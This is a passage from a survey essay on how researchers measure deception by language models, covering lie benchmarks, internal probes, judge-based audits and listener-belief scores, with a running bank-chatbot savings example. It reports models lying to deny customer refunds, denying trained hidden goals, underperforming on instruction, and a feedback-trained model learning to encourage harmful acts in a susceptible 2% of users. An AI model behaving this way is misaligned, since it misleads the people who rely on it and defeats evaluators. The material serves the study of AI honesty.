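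Both false statements and deception can be habits. Suppose training has taught a model to answer a question wrongly whenever a certain phrase appears. The model may know that the answer is wrong, or it may have learned that the phrase changes which answer is right. Models also sometimes deny having abilities that they have plainly shown elsewhere, and nobody is sure whether they know these denials are false.

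Role-play is just as hard to classify. If what the guard tells the President counts as a known falsehood because the scene is imaginary, then so does everything else the guard says, including an honest report of the incident. If we instead treat lines in a story as neither true nor false, we need to know when the model thinks it is in a story. A prompt that changes a model's beliefs also changes which of its statements are known falsehoods, as with Gemini and Qwen.

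Smith and colleagues also suggest that a good detector of known falsehoods would catch strategic deception, because deceivers must be able to say what they know to be false. That overlooks half-truths such as the savings answer. As a partial remedy, they mention questioning the model after each test and checking those answers for falsehoods. Someone could ask the savings chatbot how long the product had existed, and it would have to disclose the date, evade the question or lie.

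### The comparison with talking apes

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, raise broader objections. They compare research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Researchers were enthusiastic until Herb Terrace recorded and counted everything that his own chimpanzee, Nim, signed. He found that trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs, and that Nim's longest "sentence" was a string of 16 signs repeatedly begging for an orange.

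Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in the work on scheming. They think it relies too much on anecdotes, often lacks hypotheses and control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes results in mental terms without justification. One of their examples is the story that GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, and pretended to be blind. People who retell it often leave out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web on the model's behalf.

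They stress that models may be following instructions. In one study, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and it did. This shows that a model can underperform when told to, but not that it is inclined to do so otherwise. They also imagine a model that is instructed to recommend one dessert and then learns that another is better. Nobody would worry if it wavered between the two, but they think many alarming experiments have the same structure with a more frightening story.

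Obedience seems to affect MASK scores. Scale Labs says 15–25% of the pressure prompts in most categories, and around half of those about disinformation, directly ask the model to take a position against its beliefs. xAI thinks Grok 4.20 may have become more honest because it got better at following instructions. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models because it more often obeyed system prompts that asked for claims it knew were false. Following instructions could therefore raise or lower a score, depending on the instructions.

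Defenders of these experiments have some good answers. MASK reports rates over 1,500 items, so the complaint about anecdotes doesn't apply to it. Summerfield and colleagues themselves say that their criticisms don't fit every study and that scheming may well be possible. A model that deceives people whenever someone tells it to is a problem for anyone who has to rely on it. The analogy with actors works only because a theatre audience knows it is watching a play. But the demand for control conditions is fair, and more recent work has partly met it.

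### Checking knowledge before calling something a lie

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces KnownLieBench, in which a model works in customer service for a company that would rather not pay. In one case, the company owes a customer a refund to her card, and the model may invent a rule about opened packages to avoid giving it. Each of the 112 cases includes a customer record and a written policy based on a law or a retailer's published rules. The customer is entitled to what she asks for in 64 cases, and the other 48 test whether the model can recognise a justified refusal.

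Before the conversation, the same model reads the policy and the record and answers a neutral question about what the customer is entitled to. The researchers score the conversation for deception only if the model answers correctly. Each case has three versions, in which the model has no conflicting incentive, a private business objective that doesn't mention lying, or explicit instructions to deny the claim and give a false explanation. The simulated customer's initial trust in the agent also varies between high, medium and low, which brings the total to 1,008 conversations for each of the 18 models.

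| Model | Lied with an incentive only | Lied when told to |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.6% | 35.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.4% | 87.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.0% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53.1% | 85.9% |

These figures are for customers who started with low trust, though trust made little difference to how often models lied. Across all 18 models, they lied about a quarter of the time on average with only an incentive and 69% of the time with instructions.

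Instruction-following explains most of what Gemini 2.5 Flash did, as Summerfield and colleagues would have predicted. It explains much less about DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which lied in more than half of the cases without being told to. The model may have treated the business objective as a hint about what the company wanted, but real employers give such hints too, and some of the other models did not act on the hint.

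The knowledge check doesn't remove all the difficulties that Smith and colleagues describe. It takes place outside the conversation with the customer, and the model may suspect that both are simulations. Still, a change of belief is less likely here than in the Qwen case, because a wish to save the company money gives the model no reason to think a written policy says something different.

KnownLieBench counts a lie only if another model, acting as judge, can quote a false claim from the transcript. An agent that offered store credit and never mentioned the refund would not have lied by this measure, although the judge separately records whether the agent disclosed what the company owed. Agents also left things out in 88% of the lies about security deposits and 86% of those about vehicle recalls.

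### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also find out what a model believes by examining its internal activity as it answers. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) train probes, small programs that read a model's internal numbers and estimate whether it is saying something it believes to be false. They targeted known falsehoods to avoid the uncertainty about intent, and they say this avoids many, but not all, of the problems that Smith and colleagues raised.

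The researchers accept three kinds of evidence that a model believes something. The conversation may clearly establish it, as when a tool has just returned a result that the model then misreports. The model may say it reliably once the researchers remove any pressure to say the opposite. Or the model could hardly have done well in training without learning it. Most of the researchers' training examples are of the first kind, where anyone who reads the whole conversation can identify the falsehood.

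Their most interesting test used two models that both denied having a particular hidden goal. One had been trained to have that goal, so its denial was a lie, while the other's was honest. Nobody could have told the two apart from their words, but the probes generally could. The probes also worked well in several other settings unlike those they were trained on. This suggests that a model's knowledge that it is saying something false can often be detected, which makes a belief-based standard more practical than the difficulties with MASK might suggest. However, the researchers knew which denial was the lie only because of how the models had been trained, and Smith and colleagues warn that training a belief into a model does not always succeed.

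A simpler method is to ask the model. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) had models rate how likely their answers were to be true and how firmly they could defend them. Models often said that they could defend their deceptive answers well but that the answers were probably false. They still tended to rate these answers as unlikely to be true when shown them in a new conversation, without the instructions that had produced them. These self-reports do not prove what a model believes. Some models gave high ratings to false answers that other researchers had trained them to give to certain questions. The training may have changed the models' beliefs, or only their reports.

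It is also unclear how well results from one setting carry over to another. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared the MASK scores of 12 models with how often they won as impostors in a social game, and found no statistically significant relationship. Twelve models are too few to rule one out, and winning such a game takes skill as well as a willingness to deceive. Still, a high MASK score does not guarantee much about a model's behaviour outside short question-and-answer tests.

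### True statements that mislead

None of these methods would count the savings answer as a lie. Ren and colleagues deliberately excluded lies of omission from MASK, KnownLieBench requires a false claim, and Hollinsworth and colleagues state that they do not aim to detect "misleading but true statements".

Suppose we put the answer through MASK anyway, with the proposition that the product has missed a payment. The chatbot says no both when asked neutrally and when trying to make a sale, so MASK counts it as honest. A more relevant proposition would be that the product has a long payment record. Asked neutrally, the chatbot would say that it doesn't. But its sales answer never states that the record is long, so the judge would find no commitment either way and count the answer as evasive, which improves the honesty score. To reach a different result, the judge would have to apply the listener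 test.

The knowledge check in KnownLieBench could still be useful to someone applying a listener test, which seemed to blame a chatbot for omitting facts it did not have. Before the conversation, an evaluator could ask the chatbot when the product launched and whether a clean record over one month says much about safety. If the chatbot answers both questions correctly and then tells a saver only about the clean record, it knew enough to recognise the problem, and the evaluator can say so without deciding whether it meant to mislead anyone.

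## Experiments on what listeners are led to believe

Researchers can try to measure directly whether a chatbot leaves a saver believing that a product has a long payment record, without establishing whether the chatbot knew the product's launch date. Some record a listener's beliefs before and after a conversation and compare both with the truth. Others give a transcript to a judge, usually another language model, and ask whether the conversation would mislead someone. Neither method requires a theory of the speaker's mind, but someone still has to choose the listener and decide which facts matter.

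### Scoring a seller by the buyer's beliefs

In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had language models talk to each other. In one task, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house. The seller knows whether the house is big, whether the neighbourhood is quiet, and whether there is a garage, a basement and a backyard. In the other tasks, a nutritionist advises a patient, a charity worker asks for a donation, and two players bargain over books, hats and balls. A separate model estimates what the listener believes at each point.

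Their measure, belief misalignment, is the change in the distance between the listener's beliefs and the truth, divided by the number of replies the speaker gave:

score = (‖φ − b_end‖ − ‖φ − b_start‖) / n

Here φ lists the facts, with 1 for true and 0 for false, b lists the listener's beliefs on the same scale, and n is the number of replies. Each distance is the sum of the absolute differences between belief and truth across all the facts. A positive score means the listener ended further from the truth.

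In one example, a buyer starts out believing that a house has all five features, but it has no garage or basement, so the distance is 2. The seller describes every feature truthfully, and the buyer ends with five correct beliefs, so the distance falls to 0. Over three replies, the score is −2/3. An older measure called deceptive regret adds up all changes of belief, including changes towards the truth, so it gives this honest seller a high score for deception.

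### Agreement with human raters

Twenty people rated 60 of the dialogues for deceptiveness on a scale from 1 to 5. Abdulhai and colleagues compared these ratings with five automatic measures.

| Measure | What it is based on | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Deception rating | How strongly a reply seems intended to deceive | 0.584 |
| Falsehood count | Whether a reply gives "deliberately false information" | 0.609 |
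| Deception count | Whether a reply seems intended to deceive | 0.672 |
| Deceptive regret | How much the listener's beliefs changed in any direction | 0.738 |
| Belief misalignment | How much further from the truth the listener's beliefs moved | 0.788 |

The three measures that did worst all required a judge to assess the speaker's intentions. Even the falsehood count did, because its wording included "deliberately". The judge knew the facts but had only the dialogue as evidence of what the speaker intended. The two measures of the listener's beliefs matched people's ratings better, which suggests that people's everyday idea of deception depends heavily on the effect on the listener.

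With only 60 dialogues, the evidence is not very precise. The margin of error around 0.788 runs from about 0.67 to 0.87, which includes the figure for deceptive regret. Deceptive regret did surprisingly well for a measure that penalises honest sellers who correct a buyer's mistakes. Perhaps the raters were partly responding to how persuasive the speaker was. The raters also judged conversations between two models, so nobody measured what a human listener would have believed.

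An example from Abdulhai and colleagues shows how unreliable the estimated beliefs can be. A charity worker talks at length about a planned kitchen in Kenya and never mentions that the charity has yet to help 100 children. The deception count is zero, while belief misalignment is 0.25, which the researchers attribute to the omission. But in the beliefs they list, the donor already thought before the conversation that the charity had helped 100 children. The score rose because the donor supposedly came to believe, falsely, that the charity had high administrative costs and that it was not planning the kitchen. The model that estimated the donor's beliefs probably got the second one wrong, since the conversation was almost entirely about the kitchen.

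Subtracting the starting distance gives a score of zero to a speaker who leaves an existing mistake alone, which is reasonable up to a point. But suppose a saver is already certain that a month-old product has existed for years, and asks whether it is safe. The savings answer would also score zero, because it would reinforce her mistake without increasing it.

### Training on the listener's beliefs

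Abdulhai and colleagues also used belief misalignment as a training signal. They trained a small Llama model on the housing task, penalising it when the buyer's beliefs ended further from the truth. The trained model's misalignment score was 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the standard instruction-tuned version. Its task reward, a measure of how well the seller achieved its goal, was also lower, at 0.40 compared with 0.53.

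The researchers say that training did not significantly sacrifice performance, but the reward was about a quarter lower. Some loss seems unavoidable, because the researchers chose houses that did not fully match the buyers' wishes, and an honest seller will persuade fewer people to view a house they don't want. A simpler method, fine-tuning the model on a filtered set of dialogues, had a misalignment score of 0.25 with almost no loss of reward. Telling a model to be honest was less reliable. A larger Llama model given that instruction scored 0.75.

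The researchers describe the fall from 0.49 to 0.11 as a 78% reduction in deception. However, they had rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, and the original scores on this task generally ran from −1 to 0.5. If the rescaling was linear over that range, a buyer whose beliefs got neither better nor worse would score 0.67. Even the standard model, at 0.49, would then have left buyers better informed on average. The result would still be useful, but it would show that training made the model much more informative, not that it cut deception by 78%.

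The researchers also measured success with the same score they had used in training, so the seller may partly have learned what influences the model that estimates beliefs. The models they tested, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1, are old, so their scores are weak evidence about current chatbots. A developer could still apply the same method to newer models.

### A true remark about a garden

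The formula gives every fact the same weight, which can produce strange results. In an invented example, a house has a garden but is not structurally sound. A buyer at first gives each feature a 50% chance. The seller says, truthfully, that the owners have looked after the garden lovingly for 30 years. The buyer is now 95% sure there is a garden. She also supposes that such careful people would have looked after the building, so she is 80% sure it is sound.

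| Fact | Truth | Belief before | Belief after | Change in distance | Change with soundness weighted three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It has a garden | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| It is structurally sound | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.30 | +0.90 |
| Total | | | | −0.15 | +0.45 |

With equal weights, the score is −0.15, which would mean that the seller left the buyer better informed. But she has learned about a garden she could have seen from the window, and has become more confident that the building is sound when it may need ruinous repairs. If soundness counts three times as much as the garden, the score is +0.45. The score is positive whenever soundness counts more than 1.5 times as much as the garden.

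A listener test therefore needs a standard of materiality, as securities law has, but weighting facts by importance is not enough alone. If the seller also mentions a real garage and the buyer's belief in it rises from 0.5 to 0.95, the weighted score falls back to zero, even though she is just as wrong about the building. The seller could also lower a positive score by chatting for longer, because the formula divides by the number of replies. It would be better to check each important fact separately and fail the seller if the buyer's belief about any of them became substantially worse. This is closer to what courts do when they ask whether a particular omission made a particular statement misleading.

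The garden remark works because the buyer infers one fact from another. Abdulhai and colleagues left such inferences out of their tasks because they expected human raters to struggle to judge them reliably. In their example, a seller truthfully says that a house has many bathrooms, and the buyer assumes that it also has many bedrooms. A lie could even lead the buyer to a true belief. If the seller calls a small house with many bedrooms big, the buyer may correctly guess that it has plenty of bedrooms. The savings answer misleads through the same kind of inference, from a clean record to a long one, so these experiments only partly test how well the measure would handle it.

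The result also depends on how trusting the listener is. The researchers gave the listening model no reason to suspect deception, and their formal model assumes that the listener treats whatever the speaker states as very probably true. A more sceptical buyer would have learned less from an honest seller and been misled less by a dishonest one. Choosing how much the listener trusts the speaker partly means deciding how much trust is reasonable, as Langevoort does in presuming that companies cooperate with investors.

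Experiments with people test real listeners instead of invented ones. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), people talked with language models, some of which had hidden incentives. Participants changed their beliefs by 15.8 percentage points on average, and a harmful incentive roughly doubled the odds that they would move towards the harmful belief. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued for or against it. The researchers measured belief before and after the conversation, told participants when the model had deceived them, and arranged a second conversation in which it corrected its false claims. Such experiments are better evidence of what people come to believe, but nobody could run them on every answer a chatbot gives.

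### Asking a judge what the speaker intended

Having a language model judge transcripts is much cheaper, and some researchers ask the judge about intent. Liang and colleagues, who found that training for user satisfaction increased paltering, told their judge to look for statements that are "technically true but intentionally omit key context or details". The judge had only the text, so it could not check whether an omission was intentional. It probably flagged omissions that seemed likely to mislead someone. If so, this was in effect a listener test, and the word "intentionally" was unnecessary.

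People also found paltering hard to identify. Liang and colleagues asked 1,200 people to assess 30 conversations, with ten people judging each conversation for each kind of misleading language. Agreement about paltering was only 0.11, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This may be partly because participants saw only the user's questions and the AI's replies. Someone who doesn't know that a fund is risky can't notice that a reply has left out the risk.

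The judge agreed with the majority of these people about paltering in 70% of the conversations, and in every conversation where at least 80% of them shared a view. In a second study, 300 people read the judge's reasoning before giving their own verdicts on paltering. Their individual verdicts matched the judge's 92% of the time, but Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the reasoning probably influenced them.

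The shoppers' decisions after the conversations provide better evidence for the judge's labels. Liang and colleagues used the simulated shop to estimate how much each kind of language reduced the value of those decisions. The estimated loss from paltering rose from 0.49 to 0.89 after training for satisfaction, and paltering became the most harmful of the four kinds they studied. Unverified claims came next at 0.53. Flowery language without substance did no measurable harm, which gives some support to courts that excuse puffery.

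In one of their conversations, a shopper says that a vacuum cleaner must have a HEPA filter. The model has information showing that two of the three options have one, but the filter type of the third, the cheapest, is unspecified. Before training, the model names the two suitable machines. After training, it recommends the cheapest as one that "may meet your requirement". The shopper could easily buy the wrong machine, and we can see why without knowing the model's intentions.

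*LH-Deception* (2025) describes a judge designed to distinguish honest errors from deception in long tasks. It did not count a small arithmetic slip as deception, but it did count a figure that an agent had inflated tenfold and supported with a false formula. A human expert agreed with 15 of its 16 verdicts. In the remaining case, the agent had proposed a threshold that was not in its source, which the judge labeled falsification and the expert considered harmless. These distinctions are sensible, but the expert and the judge read the same text, so their agreement shows that they interpreted it similarly, not that they were right about the agent's intent.

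### An audit without intent

Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026) of Microsoft leave intent out of their definition of deception, the main example they use for *ASSERT*, their method for auditing AI systems. They rejected limiting deception to strategic falsehoods because a transcript alone cannot establish intent. They also rejected counting only plainly false statements because that would miss selective omissions and invented sources.

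They define deception as material misrepresentation. Before judging a conversation, the auditors choose which documents, tool results and other facts to treat as true. A system misrepresents something if it states or implies a claim that conflicts with these facts or goes beyond what they support. The misrepresentation is material if correcting it would "plausibly and non-trivially" change a user's understanding, reliance or decision. Clearly marked fiction does not count, and correcting a misrepresentation later does not erase it.

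In one of their examples, which closely resembles the savings answer, a system says that a plan is approved although the documents make approval conditional on a safety review. The savings answer would fail in the same way if the auditors had included the launch date among the designated facts. The judge must also consider what information the system had at the time, which partly solves the problem of blaming a chatbot for omitting a date it never had.

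For the main audit, Fogliato and colleagues had a model play a user in 120 conversations with GPT-5.5. In some, the user relied on the answer for a decision, and in others the user asserted something false, challenged an inconsistency or asked for an official account. GPT-5.5 also judged the conversations and found no violations in 82% of them. The researchers then changed one part of the audit at a time. Repeating it with new conversations gave results between 82% and 87%, so they treated differences of that size as noise. The share with no violations rose above 90% when they replaced the simulated user, and also when they told the judge to flag only unambiguous evidence.

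Changing the judge had the largest effect. The table shows the percentage of conversations that each judge considered free of violations.

| Judge | Conversations with GPT-5.5 | Conversations with Opus 4.7 | Conversations with Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 64% | 50% |
| Opus 4.7 | 80% | 97% | 67% |
| Grok 4.3 | 95% | 99% | 97% |

GPT-5.5 ranked itself as the most honest system, while the other two judges ranked Opus 4.7 first. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 gave the GPT-5.5 conversations almost the same total score, but they agreed on only ten of the 36 conversations that at least one of them flagged. Opus more often flagged mild concessions to an insistent user, while GPT-5.5 more often flagged literal errors. The judges still disagreed when each was asked for a single overall verdict.

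The score also depends on the number of criteria, because a conversation fails if it violates any one of up to ten that apply to it. Suppose all ten apply and the judge wrongly flags each of them 2% of the time, independently. About 18% of perfectly honest conversations would then fail (1 − 0.98¹⁰), the same proportion that failed in the main audit. Fogliato and colleagues warn that errors need not be independent, but the calculation shows why an 82% score should not be taken as a direct measure of honesty.

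Leaving out intent does not make the standard objective, since the judges had the same written definition and the same transcripts and still disagreed about how much evidence was enough. Courts deal with this by setting a burden of proof, and an evaluator could likewise fix a threshold in advance. Fogliato and colleagues expect more detailed instructions to increase agreement, but point out that the agreement would reflect the choices made in writing them. For now, a developer that reports a deception rate should say which judge it used, and a claim that one system is more honest than another should hold across several judges.

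### Comparing a claim with the code

The judge's task is easier when a system's claims can be checked against its own work. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) asked language models to write prediction programs and explain them, then compared the explanations with the code.

In one task, staff at a child-welfare hotline want to know how likely a child is to be referred again if nobody intervenes. The records include children whose families received help, which may have reduced their risk. A program trained on all the records could therefore underestimate the risk to the children whom help protects. One solution is to train it only on cases in which nobody intervened, provided that the records capture the relevant differences between children whose families received help and those whose families did not. The other tasks, on healthcare costs and earnings after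 job training, raised the same problem.

Zhang and Coston call a response misleading if it says the program estimates the intended outcome when the code does not, or if it says so while describing the code inaccurately. They did not have to determine whether the model knew better. In one case, a program learned from all the children's records, but the accompanying text said it could rank cases by the risk of another referral without intervention.

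When the prompt explained how interventions affect outcomes, the first six models tested made misleading claims in 131 of 1,619 responses (8.1%). Five newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, did so in 2 of 1,350 (0.1%). Without that explanation, the earlier models made misleading claims in 20 of 529 responses (3.8%) and the newer ones in 5 of 450 (1.1%). The earlier models misled more often with the explanation, perhaps because a model is more likely to say it has provided what the user wants when the prompt makes clear what that is.

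Without guidance, the newer models used a suitable method in only 3 of their 150 healthcare programs. But in many responses where they recognised the problem without fixing it, they included a warning, and in the employment task they did so in all 21 such responses. In one, the model wrote that its program "does not estimate earnings without training". An analyst who reads that warning is not misled about what the program does, even though the program is unsuitable.

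The definition misses some cases where silence misleads, because Zhang and Coston group responses that make no claim about the target with responses that make a qualified claim. If an analyst asks for a program that predicts the risk without intervention and receives a program without comment, she would reasonably assume that it does what she asked. If it doesn't, the response would be misleading under a listener test. It is less clear what she could reasonably assume if she didn't specify the outcome she wanted.

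The researchers also did not measure whether any analyst was misled. They cite an Anthropic experiment in which expert analysts followed their AI agents' randomly assigned preferences in 86% of choices about how to set up an analysis. This suggests analysts may not always check such claims against the code, even though they could.

### Rewarding whatever persuades

Abdulhai and colleagues rewarded a model for leaving its listener with accurate beliefs. A seller has more reason to reward a model for making the sale. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, simulated this by having two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write pitches for real electronics products. Twenty simulated customers chose between pairs of pitches, and the researchers trained the models on the winning pitches. A second training method also taught the models to predict the customers' comments.

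Another model checked each pitch for misrepresentation by comparing it with the product description, using criteria based on the US ban on deceptive commercial practices. In one example, the original pitch for a watch case did not mention its material. After the first kind of training, the pitch advertised "high-quality materials", and after the second it described soft silicone, which was not in the product description.

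| Model | Misrepresentation before training | After training on winning pitches | After also training on customers' comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |

The relative increases, of up to 57%, look larger than the absolute ones. With one pitch for each of the 1,024 test products, Qwen's largest increase would be from about 9 misleading pitches to about 15, which could easily be chance. Qwen also barely improved at winning customers, so its increase is poor evidence that winning more customers required more misrepresentation. The consistency of the results is better evidence for a real effect. Misrepresentation rose in all four comparisons, and rose in all four again, by between 6% and 47%, when El and Zou repeated the experiment with customers described by age, income and similar traits instead of biographies. In a separate task about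 social media posts, however, training increased disinformation from Qwen but reduced it from Llama.

Like the simulated customers, human participants preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions to the original model's, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). Only 2.6% of the trained model's pitches contained misrepresentations, so most of the pitches people preferred were presumably just better written. A company that looked only at its sales could not distinguish those pitches from the few that succeeded through misrepresentation, such as an invented silicone case.

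## Evidence on how differently users understand the same answer

Under securities law, courts judge every company's statements by how a single reasonable investor would understand them. A bank's chatbot answers retired accountants, teenagers with a first account and people who have just lost their jobs, and the same words may leave them believing different things. If these differences are large, a test based on a single listener could approve answers that mislead many users.

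### How well people judge what a chatbot tells them

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to estimate how likely a model's answer was to be right. Participants saw the question and the model's explanation, but not the probability that the model assigned to the answer. Given a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the model assigned a higher probability to the right one 75–78% of the time. People who had read the models' ordinary explanations gave the right one a higher estimate only 59–60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

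The wording of the explanation affected people's estimates. They trusted an answer less when it began with "I am not sure". They also trusted longer explanations more, although the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old. Newer models are right more often, but their wrong answers are probably no easier to spot.

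A court that examined an answer sentence by sentence would find nothing misleading in its length, because length is not a claim. An evaluator who measured what readers came to believe would notice the effect of that length.

People seem to learn to discount bad AI advice only when someone tells them the right answers. This matters for a listener test, which would excuse chatbots that praised every product if savers had learned to ignore the praise. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed five reasoning questions with an AI adviser that argued either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable adviser 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, they followed the unreliable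 adviser 48% of the time and the reliable one 38%, but this difference was not significant.

A saver who asks whether a product is safe may not learn for years whether the answer was right, so the bank could not assume that she had learned to discount its chatbot's answers. She may also trust the chatbot more than she would trust a person. In another of the experiments, participants followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time, though the human advisers were other participants, not experts.

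### Differences between users

Some of the variation comes from language. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, recruited 45 people who spoke English and French, 45 who spoke English and German, and 45 who spoke English and Japanese. Participants read a hard geography question and the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on emphatic openings 79% of the time in Japanese, 66% in English and 55% in French. Hedges also discouraged the same bilingual readers less in Japanese than in English. Japanese speakers hedge more often, so a hedge is presumably less informative in Japanese. If the bank's chatbot says "I think this is safe" in both languages, the Japanese version is probably a weaker warning.

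Users also differ in how often they check a chatbot's answers. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions, each with a chatbot's answer. Three of the answers were wrong. A browser extension recorded which other pages participants opened. Some checked every answer and others checked none, and how much they checked depended more on what they already thought of chatbots than on the answers.

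Participants whose trust was one standard deviation above average had about 70% higher odds of answering correctly when the chatbot was right and about 30% lower odds when it was wrong. Knowing more about chatbots helped participants when the chatbot was wrong, but feeling familiar with the topic made them do worse. Participants also agreed more with wrong answers when the chatbot was friendly and used emojis.

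Age is only weakly related to how much people trust chatbots. Enock and Metgetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, surveyed 2,002 adults. For information about health, 67% trusted chatbots at least somewhat and 18% trusted them very much. People who used chatbots every week had 3 to 4.5 times the odds of trusting them, depending on the topic. Each extra decade of age raised the odds by only 12–14% for health, law and elections, and had no clear effect on other topics. At that rate, a 40-year age gap would multiply the odds by about 1.6. The participants had signed up to an online survey platform, so they were probably more used to technology than most people. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) also reports no significant difference in trust between 56 younger and 74 older adults, although 84% of the younger group had used a language model and only 12%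 of the older group had.

Children may mean something else by trust. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), 115 learners aged 8 to 18 built their own chatbots. Some of the younger learners deliberately built chatbots that gave wrong answers and still called them trustworthy, because the chatbots did what they were built to do. A child who thinks this way could call the bank's chatbot trustworthy without believing what it says about savings. Qiu and Wang (2025), in *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots*, found that Chinese middle-school students generally trusted chatbots and overestimated their own understanding of them.

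Good information may also fail to reach the user. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what to do. Three models given the scenarios directly named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and did worse than a control group who mostly used internet searches or their own knowledge.

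Part of the problem was that users left out symptoms. But the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66–73% of conversations, so many people saw one and did not report it. In one case, two users described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. These models are old, and newer ones may ask better questions. More important for evaluators, models playing the patients did better than real people and did not reproduce the variation among them. Simulated listeners, which most experiments on belief misalignment use, could hide the same variation.

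### A model that singles out two users in a hundred

Training can direct misleading answers at the people most likely to accept them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Most rated sound advice highly, but in one version 2% gave a thumbs up for encouragement instead. The model learned to recognise these users from background notes and encourage them, while still giving everyone else sound advice. This happened even when the notes did not describe the susceptible users as gullible.

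This model scored about the same as the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Removing bad conversations from the training data only partly worked. In another task, the model had learned to lie about having booked a trip. After the researchers filtered the data with a second model, the first model stopped lying but started talking users out of booking.

The researchers decided how the susceptible users would respond, so the experiment cannot show how common such people are. But if a bank trains its chatbot on customers' ratings and a few customers reward false reassurance, the bank has reason to expect a similar result.

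A chatbot might move 98% of savers 0.1 closer to the truth about a product's risk, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the other 2% 0.8 further away. An evaluator who averaged belief misalignment over all users could easily pass it.

| Savers | Share | Change in distance from the truth | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not susceptible | 98% | −0.10 | −0.098 |
| Susceptible | 2% | +0.80 | +0.016 |
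| All | 100% | | −0.082 |

The average is negative, so savers end up better informed overall. Misleading the 2% even more would not change the result. If each of them went from certainty about the truth to certainty about a falsehood, a change of 1, the average would still be −0.078. A bank with a million customers could therefore badly mislead 20,000 of them and still pass. With the same small benefit to everyone else, the chatbot could fail only if susceptible savers made up more than 9% of the total.

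The evaluator could look at the worst results as well as the average, but would first have to find them. If 2% of users are susceptible, a random sample of 100 would include none about 13% of the time. On average it would include two, whose results might look like noise. It would be more efficient to keep a user's message the same and change only the description of the user, as Williams and colleagues did to illustrate what their model had learned.

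An evaluator who read every conversation could still miss misleading answers if they considered only how an ordinary saver would understand them. Suppose the chatbot has learned that a few customers take friendly reassurance as a guarantee, and it tells only those customers that they are in safe hands. An ordinary saver would treat this as puffery, so the evaluator would pass every one of these answers.

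### What people count as reasonable

The word "reasonable" is supposed to exclude misunderstandings that are the listener's own fault. On one legal theory, a precaution is reasonable if it is worth its cost. Jaeger (2021) tested whether ordinary people judge reasonableness this way. In four experiments, their judgments depended on what others do, and never on whether precautions were worth their cost.

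Tobia (2026), in *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science*, argues that the evidence favours an intermediate standard combining what people do with what they ought to do. Tobia, Hannikainen and colleagues, in *The Nature of Reasonableness*, compared the concept across languages, cultures, legal systems and levels of legal expertise, and their results also point to a mixture. If savers read one page of a product's terms on average but ideally would read ten, people asked how many pages a reasonable saver reads would tend to choose a number in between, perhaps three.

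This research is mainly about how people ought to behave, and it may not apply to how they ought to understand a sentence. If it does, the reasonable listener is somewhat more careful than the average one, and a listener test will leave some ordinary people unprotected. Evaluators should judge an answer before they learn what happened to the user, because people tend to call the same decision less reasonable when it turns out badly.

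The reasonable investor is more careful than many real investors. The judges in Loyalty's case assumed that a reader would connect praise for a client with a warning elsewhere in the document, but many shareholders never open such documents.

### How other laws deal with mixed audiences

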